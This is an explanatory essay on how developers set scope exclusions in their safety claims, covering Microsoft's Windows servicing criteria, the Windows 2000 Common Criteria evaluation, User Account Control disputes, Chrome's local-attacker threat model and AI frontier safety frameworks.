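# Who decides which threats an AI developer's safety claims exclude

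## What a scope exclusion is and what there is to decide

A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a product or an AI model withstands some kind of attack or avoids some kind of harm. Every such claim leaves out some threats, and a stated limit that does this is a scope exclusion. Software companies have long set such limits, and AI developers now set them both for their products and for the policies in which they promise to control severe risks. Usually the company making the claim also chooses what to exclude. Outside researchers often dispute the choice, since attackers have no reason to respect it and users may not know about it.

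### The basic terms

Microsoft's security servicing criteria for Windows, a public document, set out which reported faults the company intends to repair. They state the goal of BitLocker, the disk encryption that comes with Windows, as ensuring that nobody can obtain the encrypted data on a disk when the device is turned off. This safety claim covers a thief with a switched-off laptop. Limiting the claim to devices that are turned off is a scope exclusion, because it leaves out laptops that are running. Other exclusions in the document are more explicit. For a Windows feature that allows only approved programs to run, bypasses that require administrative rights are "not in scope".

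Exclusions follow from a threat model, the list of attackers, abilities and goals that a defence should withstand. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for people who write internet standards, says that a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. Its example is the usual model for internet protocols. Designers assume that the attacker controls nearly the whole channel between two computers and can read, alter or forge anything on it, but that neither computer is compromised. An encrypted connection to a bank's website works on these assumptions. It protects a customer from an eavesdropper on a café's wireless network but does little about spyware on the customer's own laptop.

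A security boundary is a line between parts of a system that the vendor promises to defend, and to repair when someone finds a way across. For example, Microsoft's criteria place a boundary between two people with separate accounts on the same computer. Neither should be able to read or change the other's data without authorisation, and Microsoft intends to fix faults that allow this. It makes no such promise about the line between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because administrators can already switch off the machine's protections. A Windows component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one.

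An attacker has local access if they can already use a machine or run a program on it. A colleague who sits down at an unlocked office computer has local access, and so does the author of a game installed on it. Such an attacker often then seeks privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on the system than the owner granted.

Social engineering is an attack that deceives a person into taking a harmful step. The standard example is a caller who poses as technical support and asks for a password. The glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the American standards agency, relies heavily on such cases. Attackers also use social engineering to get people to open a file or click through a warning. In those cases the user's action starts the attack, and vendors have argued that the software was not at fault.

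### Reports, rewards, records and frameworks

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes the usual process. A researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others. The vendor then prepares and tests a fix, the parties tell the public, and the people who run the software install the fix. Exclusions mostly apply during triage, when the analyst first decides whether a report is valid and in scope, so a technically perfect report can be rejected because it is out of scope.

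A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting security faults that fall within its rules. Each vendor's programme usually has its own scope document stating what outsiders may and may not report (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in the public international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It gives a publicly disclosed fault one identifier, so that everyone dealing with it knows they mean the same fault. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations write the records. Many of these organisations are vendors, which have the first opportunity to decide on faults in their own products, though people who disagree can use a dispute procedure.

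A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Most policies name dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them, and describe the protections the company will add when a model reaches a threshold. The policies cover different threats. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

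### Three uses of "out of scope"

Companies and researchers use "out of scope" for at least three situations, and mixing them up causes a lot of argument.

If a company leaves a threat out of its safety claim, it has not promised that its product withstands that kind of attack, and it may decline to fix a fault that only such an attacker could use.

A company may also decline to pay for a report. That is a budget decision, and it doesn't determine whether the safety claim covers the fault. Microsoft lists in separate columns whether it intends to service a fault and whether a bounty applies. By default, it does not issue security updates for bypasses of what it calls defence-in-depth features, which make an attack harder without fully preventing it. Yet bounty programmes cover many of these features, so a researcher can earn money for a fault that Microsoft has not promised to fix. A vendor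 with no bounty programme may still repair every fault it hears about.

The last situation concerns the method of testing. Bounty rules commonly forbid outsiders to send deceptive emails to the company's staff, break into its offices or flood its servers with traffic. Such tests can do real harm, for example to employees whom a stranger tricks for practice. Banning a test doesn't mean that the company's safety claims exclude the threat. The company may well claim that its staff accounts resist deceptive emails, and may pay a contractor to test them. But if outsiders aren't allowed to test a defence, the public has little to go on except the company's own account of how well it works.

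A researcher who receives a two-line rejection with the words "out of scope" often cannot tell which of these the company means. The difference affects what the researcher should do next, because a denied reward concerns only the researcher, but users might want to know that the safety claim excludes a threat.

### Why developers exclude threats, and why outsiders distrust it

One reason to exclude some threats is that no defence covers everything. Rescorla and Korver observe that nearly every security system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so a vendor that promised protection against all attackers would be making a false promise. Another reason is that engineering time is limited, and time spent defending against an attacker who already controls the machine leaves less for stopping one who is trying to get in from the internet.

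A claim without limits is also very hard to test. Cattell and colleagues make this point about machine learning, where everyone expects some errors. One missed message does not show that a spam filter is broken, and a developer who has promised only to "stop spam" can explain away a thousand missed messages. They propose defining a flaw relative to a stated purpose and scope. In one of their sample statements, a malware detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones, measured on each customer's accumulated data, for customers with more than 100 machines. The last condition is an exclusion that small customers may resent, but with this statement a tester knows what to measure and for which customers.

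I̶n practice the company that benefits from a narrow claim is the one that writes it, and this is the main reason for distrust.

A vendor that makes a narrow security claim has fewer faults to repair and fewer rewards to pay, and the claim can also keep faults out of the public catalogue. Under the CVE Program's rules, a physical attack on a device should not count as a vulnerability unless a security feature, supported claim or policy defends the product against it, so a vendor that claims less may have fewer vulnerabilities on record. Microsoft reserves the right to address or not address any report based on its own assessment of the risk.

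AI frameworks give outsiders less to rely on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They reflect what companies wrote, and actual practice may be better or worse. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

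An exclusion can also remain in use after the reasons for it no longer hold. In 2003, the working convention was to assume that the computers at either end of a connection were sound. Arkko and Farrell (2021) proposed additions in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* because protocols often need to protect people from devices that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests differ from those of their users. They conceded that such protection is difficult.

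Both cases seem right. The first shows that some line must exist, and the second gives a reason to check where a particular company drew it.

 

Suppose a security product stops 95% of the attacks within its stated scope, but only 40% of the attacks its users face are in scope. Of every 1,000 attacks, 400 are in scope and the product stops 380 of them. The claim therefore covers only 38% of the attacks users face, although the seller can truthfully advertise the 95% figure.

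The product might do better than that in practice. If it happened to stop half of the other 600 attacks, it would stop 680 of the 1,000, but nobody promised or measured the extra 300. Raising the 95% to 100% within the same scope would increase the share of all attacks stopped only from 38% to 40%. A competitor that stopped 80% of attacks across a scope of 70% would stop 56% of all attacks, though it would look worse in the advertisement. This calculation treats all attacks as equally harmful, which they are not. The 40% would also probably fall over time as attackers moved to routes outside the product's scope. A developer can measure the 95% in its own laboratory, but measuring the 40% requires data about attacks on real users, which is much harder to get.

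### Four separate decisions

A dispute about an exclusion usually involves several questions, and a person who can answer one of them may have no standing to answer the others. This also applies to an adjudicator, a person or body that rules on such a dispute.

The developer normally decides which threats its safety claims exclude, often through a small internal group. METR records that at OpenAI an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews and approves the threat models behind the company's framework. To decide well, such a group needs to know which attacks reach users, how much harm they do and what a defence would cost. The developer is well placed to judge the cost, but it may know less about the attacks, especially if it has discouraged people from reporting them.

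Then someone has to decide what the words mean when a case comes up that the drafters did not foresee. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that thresholds in AI frameworks often leave it unclear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. The same model could be under the threshold on one reading and over it on the other. Stelling and colleagues found that companies also used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The evidence for what an exclusion means is mostly documentary: the text, its earlier versions, the company's past rulings on similar reports, and what a reader would reasonably have understood at the time. If the company is the only interpreter, it can stretch a vague exclusion to cover a failure that has already happened.

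Outsiders often answer the technical question of whether an excluded attack is feasible. They need a working demonstration on a current version of the product, a plain statement of what the attacker must have at the start, and ideally a replication by someone with no stake in the result. Reports of real attacks are better evidence still. For the gravest AI risks, nobody can run the full demonstration because it would mean making the weapon. Developers use substitutes, such as Anthropic's trials of how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices, and people can reasonably disagree about how much these prove. Showing that an excluded attack works also doesn't settle what the company's safety claim meant, since the company may be correct that it never claimed to prevent that attack.

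The remaining decision is whether anyone can order a developer to cover a threat it has excluded. Arguing for this takes evidence that the harm from the threat outweighs the burden of covering it. Ordering it also requires authority from a law, a contract or the company's own rules, and researchers seldom have any. Cattell and colleagues write that someone whose report a software vendor rejects can only go public and campaign for recognition, although they also mention appeal routes at the CVE Program and at two bounty companies. Even a successful appeal may change little, since the CVE Program's rules provide for identifiers whether or not a fix is available, and a record does not by itself oblige the vendor to produce one. It can also be hard to find out who has the authority within AI companies. Stelling and colleagues could not establish from most of the frameworks who holds the final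 decision or a veto.

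## Windows from 2000 to 2026: assumptions, boundaries and their revision

Between 2000 and 2026, Microsoft repeatedly wrote down which attacks Windows should withstand. It defended most of these boundaries against critics and revised a few. But one early and important set of exclusions came from a government agency, through a formal evaluation that Microsoft paid for.

### The Windows 2000 certification

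The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to evaluate its product, and a government body supervises the laboratory. In the United States, that body was the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) ran together. The evaluation is based on a document called the Security Target, which lists the threats the product should counter, the conditions the vendor assumes will hold wherever people use it, and the security functions the laboratory will examine.

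A protection profile is more general and sets requirements for a whole class of products, such as operating systems. A buyer or a government can write one without any vendor's help. A vendor that claims conformance must include the profile's requirements in its own Security Target. The laboratory also awards an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how confident one can be that the product meets its requirements, however weak they are. Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives a deliberately silly example in which a vendor earns EAL4 for software that very reliably paints the screen red, even though the buyer needs software that always paints it black.

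In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate that also covered the company's process for correcting flaws (Microsoft, 2002). The work had taken several years and millions of dollars. Microsoft said the evaluation covered the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system, including virtual private networks and directory services. It did not mention the protection profile on which the certificate was based.

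That profile was the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The agency meant it for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents, and it covered malicious developers and administrators only in part. It required computers to be in buildings with controlled access, administrators to be competent and neither careless nor hostile, and users to cooperate. Any system the computers communicated with had to be under the same management and security rules. Taken literally, this meant that a Windows machine was outside the certified conditions if it opened a web page from a server under different management.

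The NSA listed no explicit threats in the profile because it derived the requirements from policies, such as giving people only the information they need to know. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) prepared the Security Target for Microsoft and also carried out the evaluation. SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) repeats the profile's assumptions almost word for word and adds nine threats that Windows was supposed to counter, including a fake log-on screen that collects passwords. A vendor could therefore claim more than the profile required, but the claims about these added threats still applied only to an environment that everyone assumed to be benign.

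The official documents disagreed about how far users could be trusted. NIAP's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) states that "users are not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to get around the security controls. This is hard to reconcile with the profile's assumption that users are cooperative. An employer worried about a dishonest clerk could have found support for opposite conclusions in these two documents about the same certificate.

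Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, translated the profile for ordinary buyers as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you completely trust its developer. He conceded that it was the most complete standardised profile for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-family systems did no better, though he thought them harder to break into. He mostly objected to the requirements, which he considered inadequate. Microsoft had spent millions to show with reasonable confidence that Windows met them.

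Shapiro also argued that EAL4 was largely a review of paperwork and did not measure the quality of the software. That seems too strong for this evaluation. NIAP's validators recorded that the laboratory ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and wrote more tests where it found the suite lacking. Still, testing whether the security functions work as described is a poor way to find flaws in the rest of an operating system. In a November 2002 email, Shapiro asked how an EAL4 result could rest on a profile designed for EAL3, but added that he might have misunderstood because he had not looked at Microsoft's additions.

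### When the buyer writes the threat list

In principle, protection profiles take the choice of threats away from the vendor. Buyers, or experts acting for them, decide what they need and then compare products that laboratories have evaluated against the same requirements. A vendor that drops an inconvenient requirement can no longer claim conformance. Since its competitors must meet the same requirements, a vendor gains nothing by narrowing its claim.

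Who writes a profile matters less than whether they face the same attackers as its readers. In the Windows 2000 case, a government wrote the threat list, and it was still too narrow for most of the people who would see the certificate. The NSA took its requirements from Defense Department criteria of 1985 and its policies from a department manual on shared computers. These suited an organisation with guarded buildings and vetted staff. By 2002 many buyers of Windows had neither, and they had connected their machines to the internet.

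Vendors also kept a good deal of choice. A blogger's reply to Shapiro, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), pointed out that profiles were optional, took independent groups a lot of time and effort, and had not caught on as their designers probably expected. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) found that a further round of Microsoft certificates three years later still relied on the old profile. Buyers could also misread the certificates. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) warned readers that a certificate confirms the features a product advertises but doesn't establish that the product will meet their needs.

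### Laws of computing, or choices of design

In 2000, while the evaluation was under way, Scott Culp of the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles vulnerability reports, published *10 Immutable Laws of Security*. It lists problems that outsiders kept reporting and that Microsoft would not patch. The first law is that once an attacker persuades you to run his program, "it's not your computer anymore". The third extends this to an attacker with unrestricted physical access, and the sixth is that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy. In November 2000 Culp published a separate list for people who run networks, *10 Immutable Laws of Security Administration*.

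Microsoft's reason was that no software vendor could fix these problems, "because they result from the way computers work". Calling something a law is much bolder than listing it as an assumption in a Security Target, because the vendor is telling buyers that no other product could do better, not just which conditions have to hold. In *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, Johansson reports that some readers remarked sarcastically that the essay let Microsoft avoid fixing serious problems, though he thought it one of the best essays on security he had read.

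Both reactions are partly right. The laws were and still are sound advice to users, but as a description of what engineers can achieve, they depended on how Windows worked in 2000. Under the first law, a hostile program gets the same powers over the computer as the person who started it, but Microsoft decides what powers an ordinary account has. Under the third, an attacker could take out the hard drive and read it in another machine. Microsoft now promises to repair faults in BitLocker that would let a thief do this with a switched-off laptop, so its safety claim now covers at least one consequence of an "immutable" law.

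### A prompt that Microsoft would not call a boundary

User rights were the weak point because over 90 percent of Windows users then ran as administrators, according to Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*. They did so partly because standard accounts were so awkward. On Windows XP, for example, a traveller with a standard account could not change the time zone. If an administrator started a hostile program, it could change anything on the machine. Standard accounts prevent much of this and, as Russinovich noted in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, also protect the antivirus and firewall settings.

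Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC) to change the habit of running programs with administrator rights. Under UAC, even an administrator's programs normally run with standard rights, and Windows asks for consent when one of them needs more. In Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (2007), Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote that UAC is not a security boundary, though many people had taken the prompt for one. Unlike attacks on the separation between two user accounts, possible attacks on UAC, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

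His reasons were compatibility and ease of use. An administrator's restricted and elevated programs run in the same account, which lets them share files and settings as older software expects, but also lets a restricted program alter what an elevated program later relies on. Microsoft could have required a special key combination before every password prompt to rule out fakes, but it judged this too tiresome for a default. Russinovich argued that UAC was still worth having because it pushed developers to write programs that work with standard rights. Anyone who wanted a real boundary could use two accounts.

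This statement was clear and honest, and it appeared where specialists would read it. Ordinary users saw only a permission dialog box, with no notice that Microsoft would not treat a way around it as a fault.

### The dispute over Windows 7

Users found Vista's UAC prompts irritating, so Microsoft cut their number in Windows 7 and let many of Windows' own programs gain administrator rights without a prompt, a change known as auto-elevation. On 30 January 2009 the blogger Long Zheng reported on istartedsomething (2009) that the new default in the test version let a program switch UAC off without user action. Zheng called the flaw blatantly simple to fix. In a passage that NT Compatible reprinted, he explained that he had gone public because Microsoft had answered reports on its feedback channel with the label "by design".

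Five days later, in istartedsomething's *Second Windows 7 beta UAC security flaw* (2009), Zheng described how malicious programs could borrow the rights of the trusted Windows programs. There were too many trusted programs to repair one at a time. The only remedy he could think of was to prompt the user for every elevation, including those of Windows' own programs, and he did not expect Microsoft to consider it.

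Jon DeVaan, who helped lead the development of Windows, gave Microsoft's defence in *Update on UAC*. He argued that the reports did not describe a vulnerability, since none of them showed how malicious software would reach the computer, and repeated that UAC was not a security boundary. Microsoft had also observed ordinary users on an early build, half with the new default and half with the setting that always asks. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions with the stricter setting and about 4% with the new default. There was no meaningful difference in malware infections between the two groups.

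The figures on irritation support DeVaan's point that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The infection figures support much less. He gave no sample size, and Microsoft counted only the infections that its own Defender software cleaned up. Attackers also had little reason to write malware for a setting that had not yet been released. The main problem is that the critics were asking what malware could do after it arrived, and the figures measured only how often it arrived.

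Most of the readers who replied to DeVaan wanted one small change, a prompt whenever anything tried to alter the UAC setting itself. One compared this to letting a child's friend help himself to a drink but not remove the bedroom locks. Another objected that installation programs usually ask for administrator rights anyway, so a malicious one would already have the rights it needed and no reason to change the setting.

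Within days Microsoft changed course, announcing in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that the UAC control panel would run with higher rights, so that other programs could not operate it, and that changing the UAC setting would require confirmation. The company said it had been preparing the first change before the row, and the second was a direct response to it. Microsoft compared the setting to a password, which people can change only after entering the old one.

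Microsoft held to its principle, writing that if an attack begins with getting code to run on the machine, "nothing after that is material". It kept auto-elevation, which left the problem in Zheng's second report unfixed. OSNews later reported that someone had released the source code for an attack, since Microsoft had made clear it had no interest in a fix. Through publicity, the critics had won an exception that the company could easily grant, but they had not won the change to auto-elevation that would have brought the prompts back.

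Later evidence favours Zheng. Google Project Zero, which searches for unknown vulnerabilities, reports that a public collection of UAC bypasses now lists 81 techniques. Major Windows updates have closed some of these, but others still work silently on Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known bypasses. In January 2025, an engineer called auto-elevation "a huge hole in the Windows security model" on Microsoft's security blog (spoofy, 2025, *Evolving the Windows User Model*).

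### Two questions for every report

Microsoft first published its servicing criteria for Windows in September 2018, turning years of scattered statements into a procedure. Under the criteria, Microsoft asks whether a reported fault violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the company's bar for servicing. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for the affected versions it still supports, "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it will by default only consider a change in the next version of Windows.

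The phrase about commercial reasonableness suggests that cost is a factor. A security update has to work on every affected supported version and on many kinds of machines, while a change in the next version can go through the ordinary cycle of development and testing.

A 2017 report shows how the questions work, although Microsoft didn't publish them until a year later. James Forshaw of Google Project Zero found a way around a UAC check that is supposed to ensure that certain privileged programs come only from folders an administrator controls. He reported the fault to MSRC.

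UAC is not a boundary, so the first question is whether the fault violates the goal of a security feature. The criteria give UAC's goal as preventing unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent. A bypass defeats that goal, but Microsoft lists UAC among its defence-in-depth features and marks it "No" for servicing, so by default the report would get no security update, whatever the fault's severity. Microsoft might still change something in a later version. In fact, Microsoft issued no security bulletin, and the fault disappeared in a later release of Windows.

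Microsoft's reason for treating such features differently is that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also have broken a real boundary or tricked the user into starting something harmful. This argument is good if the other defences hold, but it is weaker in the case of deception, where an attacker often needs to break nothing before reaching UAC. Microsoft also cited its bar for servicing when it declined to fix a flaw in Windows shortcut files.

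The procedure makes Microsoft's answers more predictable, which helps researchers decide what to work on. It also means that Microsoft makes the real decision when it classifies a feature in the table, rather than when it reviews an individual report. Whoever lists UAC as defence in depth has in effect ruled on every future bypass of it.

### The administrator and the kernel

Under the criteria, there is also no boundary between an administrator and the kernel. Microsoft added this entry in January 2019 and revised it a year later. Microsoft's reasoning is the sixth immutable law in more technical terms. Administrators belong to the part of the system that everything else has to trust, and they can uninstall updates, so a hostile administrator could remove any fix that blocked a path to the kernel.

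Critics answer that attackers who already have administrator rights still go to great trouble to reach the kernel, where they can disable security software or keep it from detecting them, and hide their own programs. The security company Avast found that attackers from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, were using a previously unknown flaw to get from administrator rights into the kernel. The flaw, CVE-2024-21338, was in a driver that comes with Windows and supports AppLocker, a feature for blocking unauthorised applications. Avast reported it to Microsoft in August 2023, and Microsoft fixed it in the monthly updates of 13 February 2024. Avast described the attacks publicly two weeks later.

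Under Microsoft's servicing criteria, a flaw that only helps an administrator gain kernel access gets no security update by default. Microsoft still issued an update for this flaw and gave it a CVE record. The criteria allow exceptions, and an attack in progress is a good reason to make one. But because of the exclusion, nobody outside the company could have known in advance whether a fix would come, or how soon. The fix took about six months, during which the attackers had a working tool. Microsoft might have taken as long to fix a flaw that the criteria cover, so the delay alone doesn't show that the exclusion slowed the fix.

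In August 2024, Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach showed that an attacker with administrator rights could take control of Windows Update and bring back old, vulnerable components while the computer still reported that it was fully up to date. Microsoft accepted part of this as a vulnerability, because Leviev could also roll back components that protect secrets from the ordinary kernel. It did not accept the takeover of the update process as a vulnerability, because in its view an administrator who gains control of the kernel has not crossed a boundary. In October, Leviev showed that the same method could undo a repair Microsoft had already made to a kernel protection.

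Leviev's objection extends beyond the kernel to the statement that a machine is fully patched, which users, employers and auditors rely on. If an attacker with administrator rights can make that statement false without anyone noticing, the exclusion undermines a safety claim that Microsoft makes elsewhere. Microsoft can correctly reply that such an attacker could falsify many other things on the machine, but that is no reason to leave the update process easy to subvert.

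Two of the exclusions also combine to undermine the criteria's kernel boundary, under which a program without administrator rights must not tamper with the kernel. On many home computers, the main user is an administrator whose programs run with reduced rights under UAC. A hostile program can get past UAC to gain full administrator rights, and then go from administrator to kernel. Microsoft does not promise to fix the faults that allow either step.

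Microsoft has meanwhile begun to defend some things against administrators. In 2000 it had written that a computer with an untrustworthy administrator has "absolutely no security". It now promises such a computer a little protection, because modern Windows can keep secrets in an isolated area that administrators can't reach, under a second, smaller kernel called the Secure Kernel. On 24 October 2024 Microsoft added a boundary between this kernel and the ordinary one to the criteria, along with one for the isolated area itself. In May 2026 it added a section on keys and credentials, which includes the goal of preventing an attacker with administrator rights from extracting certain protected keys.

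### Administrator Protection

The clearest reversal concerns UAC. A new feature, Administrator Protection, replaces UAC's usual arrangement for administrators with a security boundary that Microsoft intends to defend. Spoofy described the design in January 2025. Windows creates a separate, hidden administrator account for each user who needs one. Approved tasks run in that account, which has its own files and settings, and the elevated rights last only as long as the task. Almost all auto-elevation is gone, so Windows asks for approval every time. This is close to the remedy Zheng thought Microsoft would never consider.

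Microsoft tested the new design against 79 known UAC bypasses, and the design fully or partly stopped all but one. The company accepted that users would see more prompts, though it expected far fewer than in Vista because engineers had since removed many needless requests for administrator rights. It also offered rewards for bypasses of the new design through a bug bounty programme for test versions of Windows, while UAC bypasses still earn nothing. Spoofy wrote that the feature would eventually become the default.

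Microsoft also asked Forshaw to look at the design before release and assured him it would fix what he found. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. Some were flaws in the new code, but others were old UAC problems for which anyone could download test cases. Five of the nine came from the special permissions that Windows gives to accessibility tools such as screen readers, which need to control other programs' windows. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the release and the others in later security bulletins. It also changed the design so that accessibility tools no longer run under the user's ordinary account, which separates them much better from the elevated programs.

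The nine bypasses seem at odds with the result of 78 out of 79. But "partly stopped" can cover a wide range of outcomes, and testing against a list of known attacks covers only those its compilers thought to include. Forshaw concluded that more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of the old problems.

If Microsoft had treated UAC bypasses as faults, it might have heard about the behaviour behind one of the nine vulnerabilities long before it built a boundary on the same code. Forshaw had known for years that this odd behaviour in Windows might allow a UAC bypass. He never found a practical way to use it, and he saw no point in reporting it because UAC was not a boundary. The new design happened to make it usable. Forshaw thought that Microsoft, by making small changes to UAC, had carried almost twenty years of unfixed bypasses into the new feature, where they became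 vulnerabilities. He would have preferred a bolder design, and guessed that compatibility with existing applications had prevented one.

The new boundary also has exclusions. As Forshaw understood it, an attack counts as a bypass only if no prompt appears. A program that persuades the user to click "yes" therefore doesn't count, even if the prompt doesn't match what the program is about to do. Forshaw expected malware to keep gaining administrator rights this way. He advised against ever running Windows as an administrator, under any version of UAC.

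Microsoft released Administrator Protection for Windows 11 in an optional update, and users had to turn it on. By 1 December 2025 it had disabled the feature while it dealt with an application compatibility problem, which Forshaw thought unlikely to be connected with his findings. The May 2026 revision of Microsoft's servicing criteria still lists UAC as a feature the company does not service, and it does not mention Administrator Protection. Under those criteria, a component is a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one, so the promise to defend Administrator Protection as a boundary rests on the company's blog and the fixes it has already made.

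## Chrome, KeePass and Signal: the attacker already on the machine, 2008 to 2024

Microsoft's first immutable law is that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker persuades you to run his program. Developers of ordinary applications also used this reasoning to exclude attackers with local access from their safety claims. This led to public disputes over Google's Chrome browser (released in 2008), the free password manager KeePass, and the desktop version of the encrypted messenger Signal. Each time, the developer rejected the complaint but later changed the behaviour in question.

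### Why a local attacker seems unbeatable

The *Chrome Security FAQ* contains the fullest statement of the argument. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes it for people who report faults. Some of these people show that they can compromise Chrome by planting a malicious file where the browser will load it, or by changing the computer's configuration. Chrome's security team considers such attacks outside its threat model.

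An attacker who logs in as you, or runs software with your privileges, can read any file you can read, change your settings and replace the programs you use, including Chrome. Encryption doesn't help much, because Chrome has to decrypt your passwords whenever you log in somewhere, and an attacker with the same privileges can generally do whatever Chrome can do. Any extra check would run on a machine the attacker already controls. The Chrome team concludes that "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense", and that every other application has the same problem.

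The same reasoning covers infected machines, because code that runs in your account can do anything you can do, even if the attacker is on another continent. On this point the team refers readers to Microsoft's immutable laws. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by Microsoft's Edge developers, makes the local-attack argument for all modern browsers. The KeePass manual, available as Debian's *security.html*, quotes the first law in full.

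Defenders of the exclusion often add that a defence that cannot work is worse than none, because people will rely on it. Someone who believes a prompt protects their passwords may lend a laptop they would otherwise have locked. Chrome's team instead recommends measures the operating system enforces, such as disk encryption, a screen lock and a separate account for each person. Users can also tell Chrome not to store passwords.

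### Chrome's "show" button

In August 2013, the web developer Kember (2013) described in *Chrome's insane password security strategy* how he tried to import bookmarks from Safari, Apple's browser, into Chrome. The import window also had a ticked box for saved passwords that Kember could not untick. Chrome's settings page listed saved passwords with a "show" button beside each, so anyone at the keyboard could read them without authenticating first.

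Justin Schuh, who led Chrome's security work, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the operating system's user account was the only strong boundary for stored passwords, according to eWeek's *Is Google’s Chrome Browser’s Password Security Strategy Insane*. In a longer extract in Pixel Envy's *Chrome’s Insane Password Security Strategy*, Schuh explained that Chrome used the system's encrypted storage to protect passwords while the account was locked. Schuh considered boundaries inside an account unreliable and "mostly just theater". Chrome's team had repeatedly declined requests for a master password, a single password that unlocks all the others. According to Kember, Schuh also said that this would not change.

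Kember accepted the usual technical points but objected that Google was not being clear with its users. Google advertised Chrome on billboards and in cinemas, to people who had no idea that their passwords were so easy to see. Kember suggested borrowing a non-technical person's computer, clicking "show" next to a few saved passwords and listening to what the person says.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, took Kember's side on a public mailing list. Berners-Lee (2013) was concerned about attacks by colleagues and family members with temporary access, "not by hardened black hats". Ian Hickson, a Google engineer, answered that an unnecessary password prompt was security theatre and probably counterproductive, since it made handing over the machine seem safer than it was. Berners-Lee asked about people who had used Safari for most of their lives and had never opened Chrome's password settings.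 Chrome had changed their machines without telling them. *Chrome Security Shocker Creates Password Anxiety* (Schwartz, 2013) reported that security experts thought Google's team was focusing on details and missing the larger problem.

The two sides were mostly talking about different attackers. Schuh was right that a prompt would not stop a skilled intruder, but a nosy brother rarely has that skill, as Berners-Lee correctly argued. Google could have added that the brother can get into your accounts anyway, because Chrome fills in the passwords for him. But reading a password also lets him use it later from his own computer, and on any other site where you reused it.

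Chrome now asks for the computer account's password before it reveals a saved one, and Kember's post ends with a one-word update, "YES". The button had always worked as Kember described, and Google knew it, so publicity seems a likelier reason for the change than the discovery of a new attack. Chrome's threat model still excludes anyone who can log in as you.

### App-bound encryption

In July 2024 Google (2024) announced a defence against attackers whom Chrome's threat model excludes. It was aimed at infostealers, malware that copies secrets from a computer and sends them to criminals. The criminals particularly want cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a person logged in to a website, because with the right cookie they may not need the password.

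Chrome had protected cookies and passwords on Windows with the system's Data Protection API (DPAPI). DPAPI keeps data from other users of the same computer but decrypts it for any program running as the logged-in user. Infostealers run as that user, so DPAPI did little to stop them.

Chrome 127 introduced app-bound encryption, starting with cookies. A separate service, which runs with system privileges higher than the user's own, builds Chrome's identity into the encrypted cookie. When a program later tries to decrypt the cookie, the service checks that identity, and decryption fails unless the program is Chrome. Google compared this to the Keychain, Apple's password store on the Mac, and planned to extend the protection to passwords and payment data.

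Google conceded that malware can get around the new defence by gaining system privileges, or by injecting code into Chrome and making the request from there. Both are harder than persuading someone to run a program, and antivirus software treats both as suspicious, since legitimate programs shouldn't be injecting code into Chrome. Companies that don't let employees run downloads as administrators benefit most, because malware there can't gain higher privileges simply by requesting them. The feature doesn't work properly in organisations where people's Chrome profiles move between machines.

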